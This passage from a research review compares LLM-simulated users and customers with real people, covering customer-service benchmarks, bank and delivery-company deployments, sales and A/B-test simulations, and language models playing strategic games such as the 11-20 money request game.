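An obvious remedy is to tell the model to be less helpful. The Carnegie Mellon researchers tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
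| Information given in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and revealed slightly less at the start, which brought it closer to real people. But it expressed too much uncertainty and, although the instructions asked for frustration, less emotion than before. The index fell by 6.3 points, and the error in the agent's success rate grew. A test of one set of instructions on one model cannot show that prompting never works, and the researchers do not claim that it does. The result shows that a developer can correct several visible faults and still get a worse forecast.

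Changing the model itself may work better than giving it new instructions. In *AutoSim*, new instructions also failed to make simulated search users resemble real ones, but editing the model's weights closed the gap. A bias in the evaluation disappeared only after this change.

Training a simulator on human conversations does not guarantee a better customer. Four of the 31 simulators were specially trained to imitate users or write like people, and the agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with real people. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. It also put 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers into each message, compared with 2.6 for people. The Carnegie Mellon researchers attribute the agent's lower success to these small models' difficulty following complicated role-play instructions.

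*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes a more favourable case, in which Naous and colleagues trained simulated users on real conversations between people and assistants. The assistants' apparent performance fell substantially, which the survey attributes to the users being more realistic. But a simulated customer can cause failures either by being as vague as a real person or by being confused in ways that no person is, so a low success rate is not evidence of realism. Developers have to compare that rate with real people's results on the same tasks and check that the conversations fail for the same reasons.

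### Four countries and two dialects

*Lost in Simulation*, by researchers at Cohere and the University of California, Irvine, compares simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o played both the agent and the simulated customer. The researchers ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, grouped the tasks by the agent's number of successes, from zero to five, and chose three from each of the six groups. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks.

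The agent's success rate depended on which model simulated the customers. Across all 115 retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customers and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake a difference like this for an improvement in the agent.

The results also depended on who the real customers were. In the United States, the researchers recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

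| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

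With simulated customers, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of these tasks, which happened to match its average with speakers of Standard American English. Testing on simulated customers would therefore have overestimated its success with speakers of African American Vernacular English by about 11 points. The gap between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 members, so its figure is less certain. The study also cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups, because all the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black. Differences between the countries were not significant.

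Even the match for Standard American English is partly due to errors that cancelled out, because the simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Among all American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks on which it had always failed with simulated customers, but in only 39.0% of those on which it had succeeded 60% of the time.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers sorted them. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 25%, it has a 24% chance of failing five times in a row (0.75 to the fifth power), and the researchers would then count its success rate on that task as zero. With fresh simulated runs, the rate for the hardest group would probably rise above zero and the gap with real people would shrink. Sorting doesn't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every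 group with the same simulated results.

Simulated and real conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones, for example by misunderstanding or only partly following the instructions. Developers who studied only the simulated failures would work on how the agent carries out tasks and could miss its difficulty helping confused customers.

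Here too, new instructions reduced the error for some groups and increased it for others. Limiting how often the simulated customers could be polite lowered the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city lowered the error for India (−7.9), barely changed it for Nigeria (+0.5) and raised it for Kenya (+8.6). These changes are hard to interpret precisely because the researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty again after each change, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level when politeness was limited.

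### A simulated shopper meets a worse assistant

The medical and τ-bench comparisons mostly measure how well simulated people match real ones with a single AI system. A developer also needs to know what will happen when the system changes, which is a matter of response fidelity. At Google, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConvApparel* by letting people shop for clothes with two chatbots, a helpful one and a bad one that misread keywords, drifted into trivia and searched with incomplete product information. They sent about one shopping task in five to the bad chatbot without telling shoppers which one they were using.

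The 897 paid participants held 4,146 conversations. After each one, they reviewed it and reported how they had felt at every turn. Average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good chatbot and 0.23 with the bad one, and average frustration was 0.06 and 0.16, respectively.

The researchers then built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, including one to quit if it became too annoyed. At every turn, the second also received the three real conversations most similar to the current one. The third was a model they trained further on the real conversations. For the main test, they built the second and third using only conversations with the good chatbot, then let them talk to the bad one.

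Both versions changed in the same direction as people had. They showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, although nobody had shown them a conversation with the bad chatbot. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in *ConvApparel*, a post on Google's research site, write that the version with written instructions remained "unnaturally polite and patient". The second version also adapted in the opposite direction, from bad conversations to the good chatbot.

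Yet all three were easy to recognise as artificial. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being human, and even a simple program that counted words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. The two versions built on real conversations thus resembled real people poorly but had some response fidelity. The refund shop can tolerate simulated customers whose grammar is too good if they give up, complain and try again when real ones would.

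The test's bad chatbot was bad in only one way, so the result doesn't show how simulated shoppers would react to a slow, verbose or overly formal one. The test also compared a good chatbot with a terrible one, while developers usually need to compare two versions that are nearly equal. Simulated shoppers cannot report their feelings, so a language model inferred frustration from both real and simulated conversations. Its scores correlated only weakly with what real shoppers said they felt (about 0.17), though human observers did no better. Real shoppers accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from the bad chatbot, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger for how shoppers felt than for what they bought.

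### The people were acting too

In all these experiments, the real people were role-playing. The Oxford participants did not have the headache in their scenario, and the τ-bench customers did not own the air purifier in theirs. A patient in pain may describe symptoms more fully, or less clearly if frightened, and a customer with real money at stake may persist longer. The studies therefore measure how much simulated people differ from role-players, and the difference from real patients and customers could be larger or smaller.

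The Carnegie Mellon researchers may also have made their role-players look more orderly than they were. They used GPT-5 to check whether participants had played their part properly and kept only the conversations it approved. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. If it tended to reject the messier ones, the index understates how much real customers differ from simulated ones.

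The chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024, and a newer one might ask the patient with gallstones where the pain is. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether this would help real users. The τ-bench comparison from Carnegie Mellon used a much newer agent and included Gemini 3.1 Pro among its simulators, so newer models alone do not appear to make simulated customers realistic.

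Both τ-bench studies cover only customer service, and one has only 18 tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) extends the comparison to coding and writing, where 24 simulators also behaved very differently from real users. Combining two simulators with complementary habits came closer to real users than either did alone. This could also help the shop if one model's customers are too patient and another's give up too early, but the mixture would still have to be checked against real people.

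Role-play also gives the customer a fixed goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user in such tests cannot decide it no longer wants what its instructions tell it to want. The people on τ-bench had the same instructions, so comparing them with simulated customers cannot show how many real customers would lose interest, buy elsewhere or never have wanted the product. Measuring that requires records of what paying customers did.

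## Simulated customers checked against live business results

A company with a working service can compare simulated customers with real customers rather than role-players. It can use records of real conversations or run an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to two versions of a product and compares the results. Engineers at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, used simulated customers to help choose a better customer service agent. At a Chinese matchmaking service, simulated customers were much more receptive to a sales pitch than real ones.

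### Choosing a card agent at Nubank

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests changes to an agent that answers questions about bank cards, such as where a new card is. The engineers start with a hypothesis, for example that new instructions will reduce unnecessary transfers to human staff, and decide in advance what result would count as success. They run simulated conversations with the current agent and the candidate, using the same simulator settings and mix of requests, and have language models grade both sets by the same standards. A candidate that meets the criterion becomes eligible for a live A/B test. Otherwise, the engineers revise it and compare it with the same current agent again. They leave small or unclear differences for live tests to settle.

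The customers come from Snowglobe, a simulator made by the company Guardrails AI. A language model plays each customer and replies to the agent's messages. When the agent tries to look up a delivery or order a replacement card, Snowglobe intercepts the request before it reaches the bank's systems, and the model handling that customer invents a reply in the correct format. Its replies must stay consistent, so a card that was in transit can't become delivered unless something has happened in between. No real customer's data or card is at risk, but the simulation can't reveal slow responses, faults in the bank's systems or the lasting effects of an action.

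The researchers checked the simulator on four versions of the agent that Nubank had deployed, comparing 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each version. They graded every conversation on five points, such as whether the agent mishandled a request for a new card. They also built a simpler simulator, in which one language model played the customer and another answered the agent's requests for data.

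| Version of the agent | Failed checks, real customers | Failed checks, Snowglobe | Failed checks, simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two, and its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. The simpler simulator rated version 4 the worst, although that version did best with real customers, so a developer who relied on this simulator might have discarded a good agent.

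Four versions are too few to establish that Snowglobe ranks agents well. It ordered five of the six pairs correctly, but a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. Snowglobe also showed almost no difference between versions 1 and 3, where the real difference was 4.5 points, and it exaggerated the faults of version 2. These results support the engineers' decision to use it only for large differences.

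Seven experts from the bank's field could usually tell Snowglobe's simulated customers from real ones. They read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations without knowing which were which, and correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones. That is 77% overall, compared with about 50% for guessing. Differences in length may have helped them. The typical real customer wrote 19 words in three messages, while the typical simulated one wrote 111 words in six. About a quarter of real customers sent only one message.

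### The live results at Nubank

The bank then used the simulator to develop Card Management, a newer agent that handles more kinds of requests. The first version transferred customers to staff unnecessarily in 22.4% of simulated conversations. The next three versions were worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, and the fifth cut the rate to 16.0%. In a live A/B test, Card Management beat the older agent by 4.90 percentage points on the self-service rate, the share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a person. Its satisfaction score was 36.69 points higher (95% confidence interval 32.81 to 40.57). This score, which ranges from −100 to 100, is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not.

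The satisfaction gain is large, but it provides little evidence about the simulator's accuracy. The simulated test compared unnecessary transfers across versions of Card Management, while the live test compared customer satisfaction between Card Management and a different agent. Customers may have been happier because the newer agent could do more for them. The three rejected revisions never went live, so nobody knows whether rejecting them was correct.

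A second live test is better evidence because both agents had the same job. The bank wanted to replace GPT-5.2, the language model behind Card Management, with a model with public weights. The engineers tried many models and settings in over 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Qwen3.5-122B. It left 22.6% of simulated conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.2. But it failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of cases, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2, so the engineers improved its instructions before the live test. With real customers, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 points (interval 7.95 to 9.69), and satisfaction did not change significantly.

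Here the simulation suggested a good candidate and revealed a weakness that the engineers could fix before customers encountered it. It also revealed a setup in which the software could not read the model's tool calls. This is only one success, however, and the live test cannot show whether another candidate would have done better. Two of the paper's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI and the rest for Nubank, so both companies have an interest in a favourable account. The randomised live tests limit how much that interest could affect the main figures, but no independent team has yet repeated the comparison of the four versions.

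### A high pass rate with dissatisfied customers

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, replaced GPT-5.4 with its own smaller model in customer service for food delivery. The first version of the smaller model passed 93.0% of simulated cases, but satisfaction among live customers was 4.6 percentage points lower than with GPT-5.4.

Meituan's simulation checks facts more strictly than Nubank's. A separate program tracks each order and changes it only when the agent carries out a valid action, so an agent that merely claims to have paid a refund fails. The simulated customer can't see the order's status, so it can't reveal information the agent should have looked up. The agent passes a case if it takes the required steps, avoids forbidden ones and reaches the right outcome, regardless of its politeness or wording.

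Meituan then retrained the model five times on its own mistakes. Its pass rate rose only to 94.1%, still below GPT-5.4's, but its customer satisfaction rose to 1.7 points above GPT-5.4's in the latest period. Jiang and colleagues also had the simulated conversations inspected for errors, including poor wording. The share with a confirmed error fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Unlike the pass rate, this measure matched customers' preferences, favouring GPT-5.4 at the start and the smaller model at the end. The same simulated conversations can therefore give a misleading or a useful forecast, depending on what developers measure.

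### Customers who lose interest

A sales agent talks to people who may decide they want nothing, unlike a customer asking where a card is, who already wants an answer. Liang Chen studied this in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, using the records of a Chinese matchmaking service whose customers were parents looking for a partner for their adult child. An AI sales agent had held 2,790 conversations with these parents, and 793 ended in a verified payment.

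Chen's method is the reverse of OpenAI's replay, because the agent's messages stay as recorded and a language model writes the customer's next one. Chen stopped each conversation at three points, about 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. At each point, the simulator received the conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the next message. Another model then assigned both the real and the simulated message to one of five stages, from 0 to 4: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering and deciding. The error at each point is

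D = stage of the simulated message − stage of the real message

so a positive value means that the simulated customer was closer to buying. In 374 conversations, the average error was +0.40 for customers who never paid and +0.09 for those who did. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and considered buying in 21.9%, while simulated ones resisted in 13.5% and considered buying in 40.1%. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked how much the service cost. Simulated non-buyers did not reach the deciding stage any more often than real ones, so the simulator exaggerated interest rather than inventing sales.

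The error for buyers is low partly because opposite errors cancel out in the average. The simulator made buyers too keen early on (+0.20) and too reluctant near the end (−0.20). They also considered buying in 46.6% of simulated messages, compared with 33.7% of real ones. The test includes only moments when the real customer wrote back, so it misses people who stopped replying and may understate how often real customers leave.

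### How an agent could learn to push

The size of the error depended on what the agent had just done. Chen grouped 595 of the messages by the agent's previous move.

| Agent's previous message | Real customers considering | Simulated customers considering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Friendly small talk | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Answer to an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |
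| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% |

Developers can tune an agent by having it talk to simulated customers and reinforcing whatever moves them closer to buying. If a pitch annoys the customers it doesn't persuade, it might be worth making only when it gets more than 60% of customers to consider the purchase. It gets 45.3% of real customers to do so, which means the agent should hold back. But it gets 75.2% of simulated customers to do so, so tuning rewards the pitch and the agent makes it more often. Simulated customers also resisted less after a push to close the sale (10.7%, compared with 18.9% for real customers), which reduces the penalty for pressing too hard.

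This is an inference from the customers' replies, since Chen did not tune an agent on the simulator and release it. Chen's claim that pitches meet resistance or no movement in reality is too strong. Real customers resisted after 11.8% of pitches, about as often as after neutral questions (10.6%), and nearly half considered buying. Still, the simulator overstates how well a pitch works, which matters most when the agent has to decide whether to stop.

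### Permission to walk away

In a further test on 200 conversations, Chen told the simulated customers that they could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. The average error fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed.

| Instructions to the simulator | Error for non-buyers | Error for buyers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| May be uninterested | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

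The instruction lowered both figures by about 0.3. It made every simulated customer more reluctant, including those whose real counterparts were about to pay, because it gave the model no way to recognise who was losing interest. A test bed could therefore produce the right number of refusals but from the wrong customers. An agent tested on it would get little practice at telling a hesitant buyer from someone who wants to be left alone.

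Chen concludes that the simulator still misrepresents customers' decisions, but part of the remaining gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far. One then writes "Busy" and never pays, while the other names a payment date and pays. Nothing in the earlier conversation distinguishes them, so the best possible simulator would give each reply half the time. Its replies would be right on average, but when grouped by outcome, they would look too keen compared with those of the parent who never paid and too reluctant compared with those of the parent who did.

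The gap between buyers and non-buyers thus reflects both signs the simulator missed and decisions nobody could have foreseen, and the study does not separate the two. One way to separate them would be to test how well experienced salespeople can predict, from the same unfinished conversations, who will pay. This objection does not affect the exaggerated response to pitches, which Chen measured without sorting customers by outcome.

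The gap also appeared with a different simulator model and with a different model assigning the stages. But no person checked the assigned stages, and the data come from one service in which parents negotiate for their children and often refuse indirectly, so simulated customers elsewhere might err by a different amount.

### Forecasting A/B tests

Advertisements and shop designs also try to change people's decisions, and companies have years of A/B tests to check simulations against. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) used 67 past marketing tests from a large online shop. For each test, it simulated 1,000 customers, each based on a real participant. Every simulated customer saw both versions and decided whether to click.

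The simulation predicted the direction of the real result in 70% of tests. Always predicting that the new version would win would have been right in 57%, and the simulator tended to predict this anyway. The simulator's decision (launch, reject or inconclusive) matched the one the real data supported in only 41% of tests, compared with 33% for guessing. Hut and Masoero do not regard the 70% as clear evidence that the simulator can tell good changes from bad ones.

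The real tests were also noisy. The researchers estimate that if the shop reran each test, the two results would agree on direction only 69% of the time. A forecaster could still score above 69%. If every test had an 81% chance of showing the true direction, two runs would agree in 0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 69% of cases, but a forecaster who knew the true direction would match the test result 81% of the time.

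Two other studies report higher rates. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) comes from Amazon and tests marketing designs, as Hut and Masoero's study did. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) comes from Shopify, which provides software for online shops. It sent 600 simulated shoppers through the old and new designs of each shop in a real web browser.

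| Study | Real tests | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hut and Masoero | 67 marketing designs, measured by clicks | 70% |
| Benomar and colleagues | 20 designs measured by clicks | 75% |
| Benomar and colleagues | 20 designs measured by subscriptions | 80% |
| Li and colleagues | 50 shop redesigns, measured by items added to the cart | 77% |

The higher figures come from tests with clearer outcomes. Benomar and colleagues began with more than 90 tests and removed those whose real outcome was uncertain. Li and colleagues kept only shops with enough visitors and a substantial change in design. This makes the results easier to check, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which changes will have a clear effect.

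Small choices in the simulation also changed accuracy substantially. When Benomar and colleagues showed simulated customers one design at a time, at most 45% of predictions were correct. The 75% and 80% results came from showing both designs together and asking for a rating of each. Benomar's team chose the best format using the same 40 tests, so it may do worse on new ones. Li and colleagues got 77% with detailed buyer profiles taken from each shop's records, but 44% when the profiles kept only a shopping goal and left out habits and values.

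Forecasts of size were worse than forecasts of direction. In Hut and Masoero's study, the typical error was several times larger than the typical real effect. They reduced the squared error about 77-fold on 16 tests by simulating a period before each test, when the real clicks were already known, and using the difference between simulated and real clicks to correct the later forecasts. But most of the real effects were small, so a forecast of no effect would also have had a small error. Forecasts also varied widely between simulators. *UserArena* (2026), a test of simulated shoppers, compares several simulators on the same real change to a shop's product ranking. One specialised simulator predicted an effect 71% as large as the real one and another predicted an effect 2% as large, while two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated it.

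### Service tasks and persuasion

The Nubank engineers mostly graded the agent's conduct, such as whether it asked for the right details and transferred customers only when necessary. For this, the simulated customers had to bring the right problem and respond sensibly. A simulated customer who writes 111 words instead of 19 can still reveal that the agent looks up the wrong information. But in a sales conversation, the result is the customer's decision, so any bias in the simulated customer directly biases the score.

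Such a bias would matter less for ranking versions of an agent if it were the same for all of them, but in Chen's data it varied. The simulator overstated interest by 30 percentage points after a pitch and by 1 point after a neutral question. A simulated comparison of a pushy sales agent with a patient one would therefore favour the pushy one. Versions of a service agent can also trigger different biases, for example if one apologises more, but Nubank's checks depended less on whether the customer was persuaded.

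This explanation fits the cases, but nobody has tested it directly by ranking sales agents with Chen's simulated customers and comparing the ranking with real sales. Software engineer Spurthi Tallam proposes a check of this kind in *When AI plays the customer*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times. A company would test several pairs of agent versions to see whether the same version wins in simulation and in real conversations. It would also compare how simulated and real customers behave and react, using records that include dropped calls and abandoned chats. Tallam argues that a simulator that only ranks versions correctly can help a company choose between them but cannot predict how often either will succeed.

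The refund shop has both kinds of problem. Simulated customers could help it find which version of its agent reads the returns policy correctly, since the customer only has to present a case. Testing how to word a refusal is more like testing sales, because the result depends on whether the customer accepts it, argues or tries another story. If the simulated customers give in too easily to a firm tone, the shop will choose the firmest agent and find out how many honest customers it drives away only after deployment.

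## Language models as players in strategic games

A customer deciding whether to claim that a parcel arrived empty has to guess how the refund agent will react, and the shop has to guess which stories customers will try. Economists study this kind of guessing with games, in which each player's earnings depend on what the others choose. Games are also a convenient way to compare people with language models, because both can play by the same rules and researchers can count every choice.

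### The 11-20 money request game

The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published a game in 2012 that shows how far ahead people think. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without seeing the other's request. Each receives the amount requested, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20.

A player who ignores the opponent asks for 20, the largest guaranteed sum. A player who expects this asks for 19 and gets 39. A player who expects 19 asks for 18 and gets 38, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, and a player at any higher level k chooses the best reply to level k − 1. In this game, a request of 20 − k suggests a level-k player.

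Standard game theory instead looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of the 11-20 game, both players choose at random, with the probabilities in the table's second column. A player who requests 17 then earns 17 + 20 × 0.15 = 20 shekels on average, because the opponent requests 18 in 15% of games. Every other request from 15 to 20 also earns 20 on average, so neither player has a reason to switch.

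| Request | Equilibrium, original game | Students, original game | Students, "costless" version | Students, "cycle" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 15% | 13% |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 40% | 47% |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 21% | 22% |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 9% | 10% |
| 16 or less | 50% | 20% | 16% | 7% |

Most of Arad and Rubinstein's students thought one to three steps ahead. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays 17 shekels plus any bonus, so players lose nothing by undercutting further. In the cycle version, a player also earns the bonus by asking for 20 when the opponent asks for 11. This rule doesn't change the equilibrium, but the share of students who asked for 19 rose from 12% to 47%, which a forecast based on the equilibrium would have missed.

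In *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026), GPT-4o played the original game 1,000 times and asked for 19 in 87% of games. A bargaining agent trained against GPT-4o would learn to ask for 18, which earns 18 + 20 × 0.87 = 35.4 shekels on average. Against the students, the same request earns 18 + 20 × 0.12 = 20.4, barely more than the 20 that any player can get for certain. The best request against the students is 17, which earns 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23. Training against simulated players who think only one step ahead would therefore produce an agent that asks for slightly too much when playing people and greatly overestimates its earnings.

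### Simulated players fitted to human data

Manning and Horton tried to correct this with level-k theory. They wrote ten instructions, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and had GPT-4o play under each one. They calculated which mixture of the ten came closest to the students' requests in the original game. The quoted instruction received 47% of the weight, and one describing a player who varied between levels 0 and 5 received 34%. Most of the rest went to players who picked low numbers at random.

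They measured the remaining error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where P(x) is the share of people who make request x and Q(x) is the share of simulated players who do. It is 0 when the two distributions match. The mixture reduced D from 2.7 to 0.3 in the original game. More importantly, it reduced D from 0.93 to 0.15 in the costless version and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the cycle version, although the researchers had not used data from either to choose the weights.

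A fitted comparison population consisted of ten simulated players who each always picked one particular number. It matched the original data perfectly (D = 0), but its members could not react to new rules, so it had no response fidelity and did worse than the untuned model in both other versions of the game. Fitting a mixture of historical figures put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar and barely improved on the untuned model, even in the original game.

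The main test of transfer used games that nobody had played. Manning and Horton varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, which gave 883,320 possible games. Some reward undercutting and others reward cooperation. They drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people online, about three per game. They had built the simulated players months earlier and did not adjust them. For each human choice, they compared the probability that the fitted players gave it with the probability under another forecast:

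Λ = average of [log P_fitted(choice) − log P_other(choice)]

On average, the fitted players gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as untuned GPT-4o did (Λ = 0.43, and e^0.43 ≈ 1.54). The ratio was 1.38 against the Nash equilibrium and 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model, an established relative of level-k in which each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels. All three differences were statistically significant.

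The ratio was only 1.22, however, against a forecast that gave every option the same probability. In a game with ten options, that forecast gives each one 10%, so the fitted players gave people's choices about 12%. The untuned model and both theories therefore did worse than random guessing, even though the researchers had mixed 20% random choice into the forecasts from GPT-4o and the equilibrium. The fitted players did predict people better, but much of their gain came from avoiding confident errors.

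Because the games were drawn at random, the result extends to all 883,320 games in the set, but not to other situations such as haggling over a refund. Manning and Horton suggest that because language models can read a new policy and reason about it, they may be less likely than economic models to fail when the policy changes people's behaviour. Participants played only once, so the experiments support this for people's first reaction to new rules, but not for what they learn after weeks of trying. Manning and Horton tested only GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Both have a financial interest in a company whose software they used for the simulations.

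### More capable models in repeated games

A player usually needs several attempts to exploit an agent, trying something, seeing the reaction and adjusting. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this with rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used records of 411 people who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, or bots, and had four language models play the same bots. Some bots followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as choosing the move that beats the opponent's last one. Others tracked the opponent's habits and chose moves to counter them.

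Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the fixed-pattern bots more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People's win rate eventually came close to theirs. The three models also did better against two complicated bots that people beat no more often than chance. GPT OSS 120B, a weaker model, won less often as the game went on.

To explain the difference, the researchers automatically searched for short computer programs that predict each player's next move. The program that best described people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the Gemini models counted what the opponent played after each of the opponent's own previous moves. If a bot keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors, the first count is the same for every move and doesn't help predict the next one, while the second shows that paper always follows rock. People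 can still learn to beat such a bot because their program also records which of their own moves have worked in similar situations. Wang and colleagues present these programs as hypotheses about how each player decides, since a program can predict moves without working as the player does.

The models did not become steadily more like people as they grew more capable. In an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played a ten-round version no better than chance, and GPT-4 still played worse than people. The stronger models of 2025 played better than people. The three strong models were also easier to predict from each other's programs than from the human one, so they resembled one another more than they resembled people.

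Suppose the refund shop's agent gives in whenever a customer mentions a chargeback, a payment reversal by the bank. Simulated customers based on a strong model may discover this after a few conversations, which is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses. But they would poorly predict how quickly ordinary people will discover it. They may be a better model of professional fraudsters, some of whom reportedly already use language models.

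### People vary more than models

A population also needs the right mixture of strategies. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared people and models in a game about two companies racing to develop AI. In each round, both companies choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and pays more immediately. After the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending at the close of each round. The company in front wins a prize of 100, but may then suffer a setback and lose everything, with probability

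q = p × (unsafe rounds / all rounds)

where p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the version of the game. With p = 0.6, a winner who chose unsafe development in six of nine rounds loses everything 40% of the time.

The researchers compared 340 human records from an earlier experiment with 60 from each of seven models. They also derived four player types from the humans' choices over the whole race and assigned each model player to the nearest type.

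| Players | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Cautious start | Aggressive start or copies opponent | Takes risks to catch up | Sticks to previous choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39.0% | 49.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 51.7% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 77.5% | 20.8% | 1.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
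| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average and was the only model with players of all four types, but its players reacted differently from people. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of people's choices, while nothing predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. Claude Opus 5, the most capable model in the table, had less varied players than GPT-5.4-nano, so here too greater capability did not bring the models closer to people.

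The four types overlap, so the percentages are approximate. All the models also played without a persona, the condition most likely to produce uniform behaviour. Combining several models, which helped with simulated users in coding and writing, might cover more of the range of human behaviour.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a simulated player could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 97.4% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22.2% of questions about how a move changes the state of the race. It could still choose a valid move every round, so its play might look strategic even when it had lost track of who was ahead. Pham and colleagues did not run this test on the stronger models in the table. A developer can run a similar check on simulated customers by asking them mid-conversation what the agent has offered so far.

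Whether too little variety distorts a group's result depends on the process. In a language-model version of Schelling's segregation model described by Wu and colleagues, separate neighbourhoods formed even though the residents were fairly alike. The spread of a trick can be far more sensitive to variety. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models, each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose that among 100 customers, one will use the empty-parcel story without any example, another after one person has used it, another after two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up using it. If every customer instead has the average threshold of 49.5, nobody goes first, so nobody ever uses it.

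### Punishment, gossip and cooperation in groups

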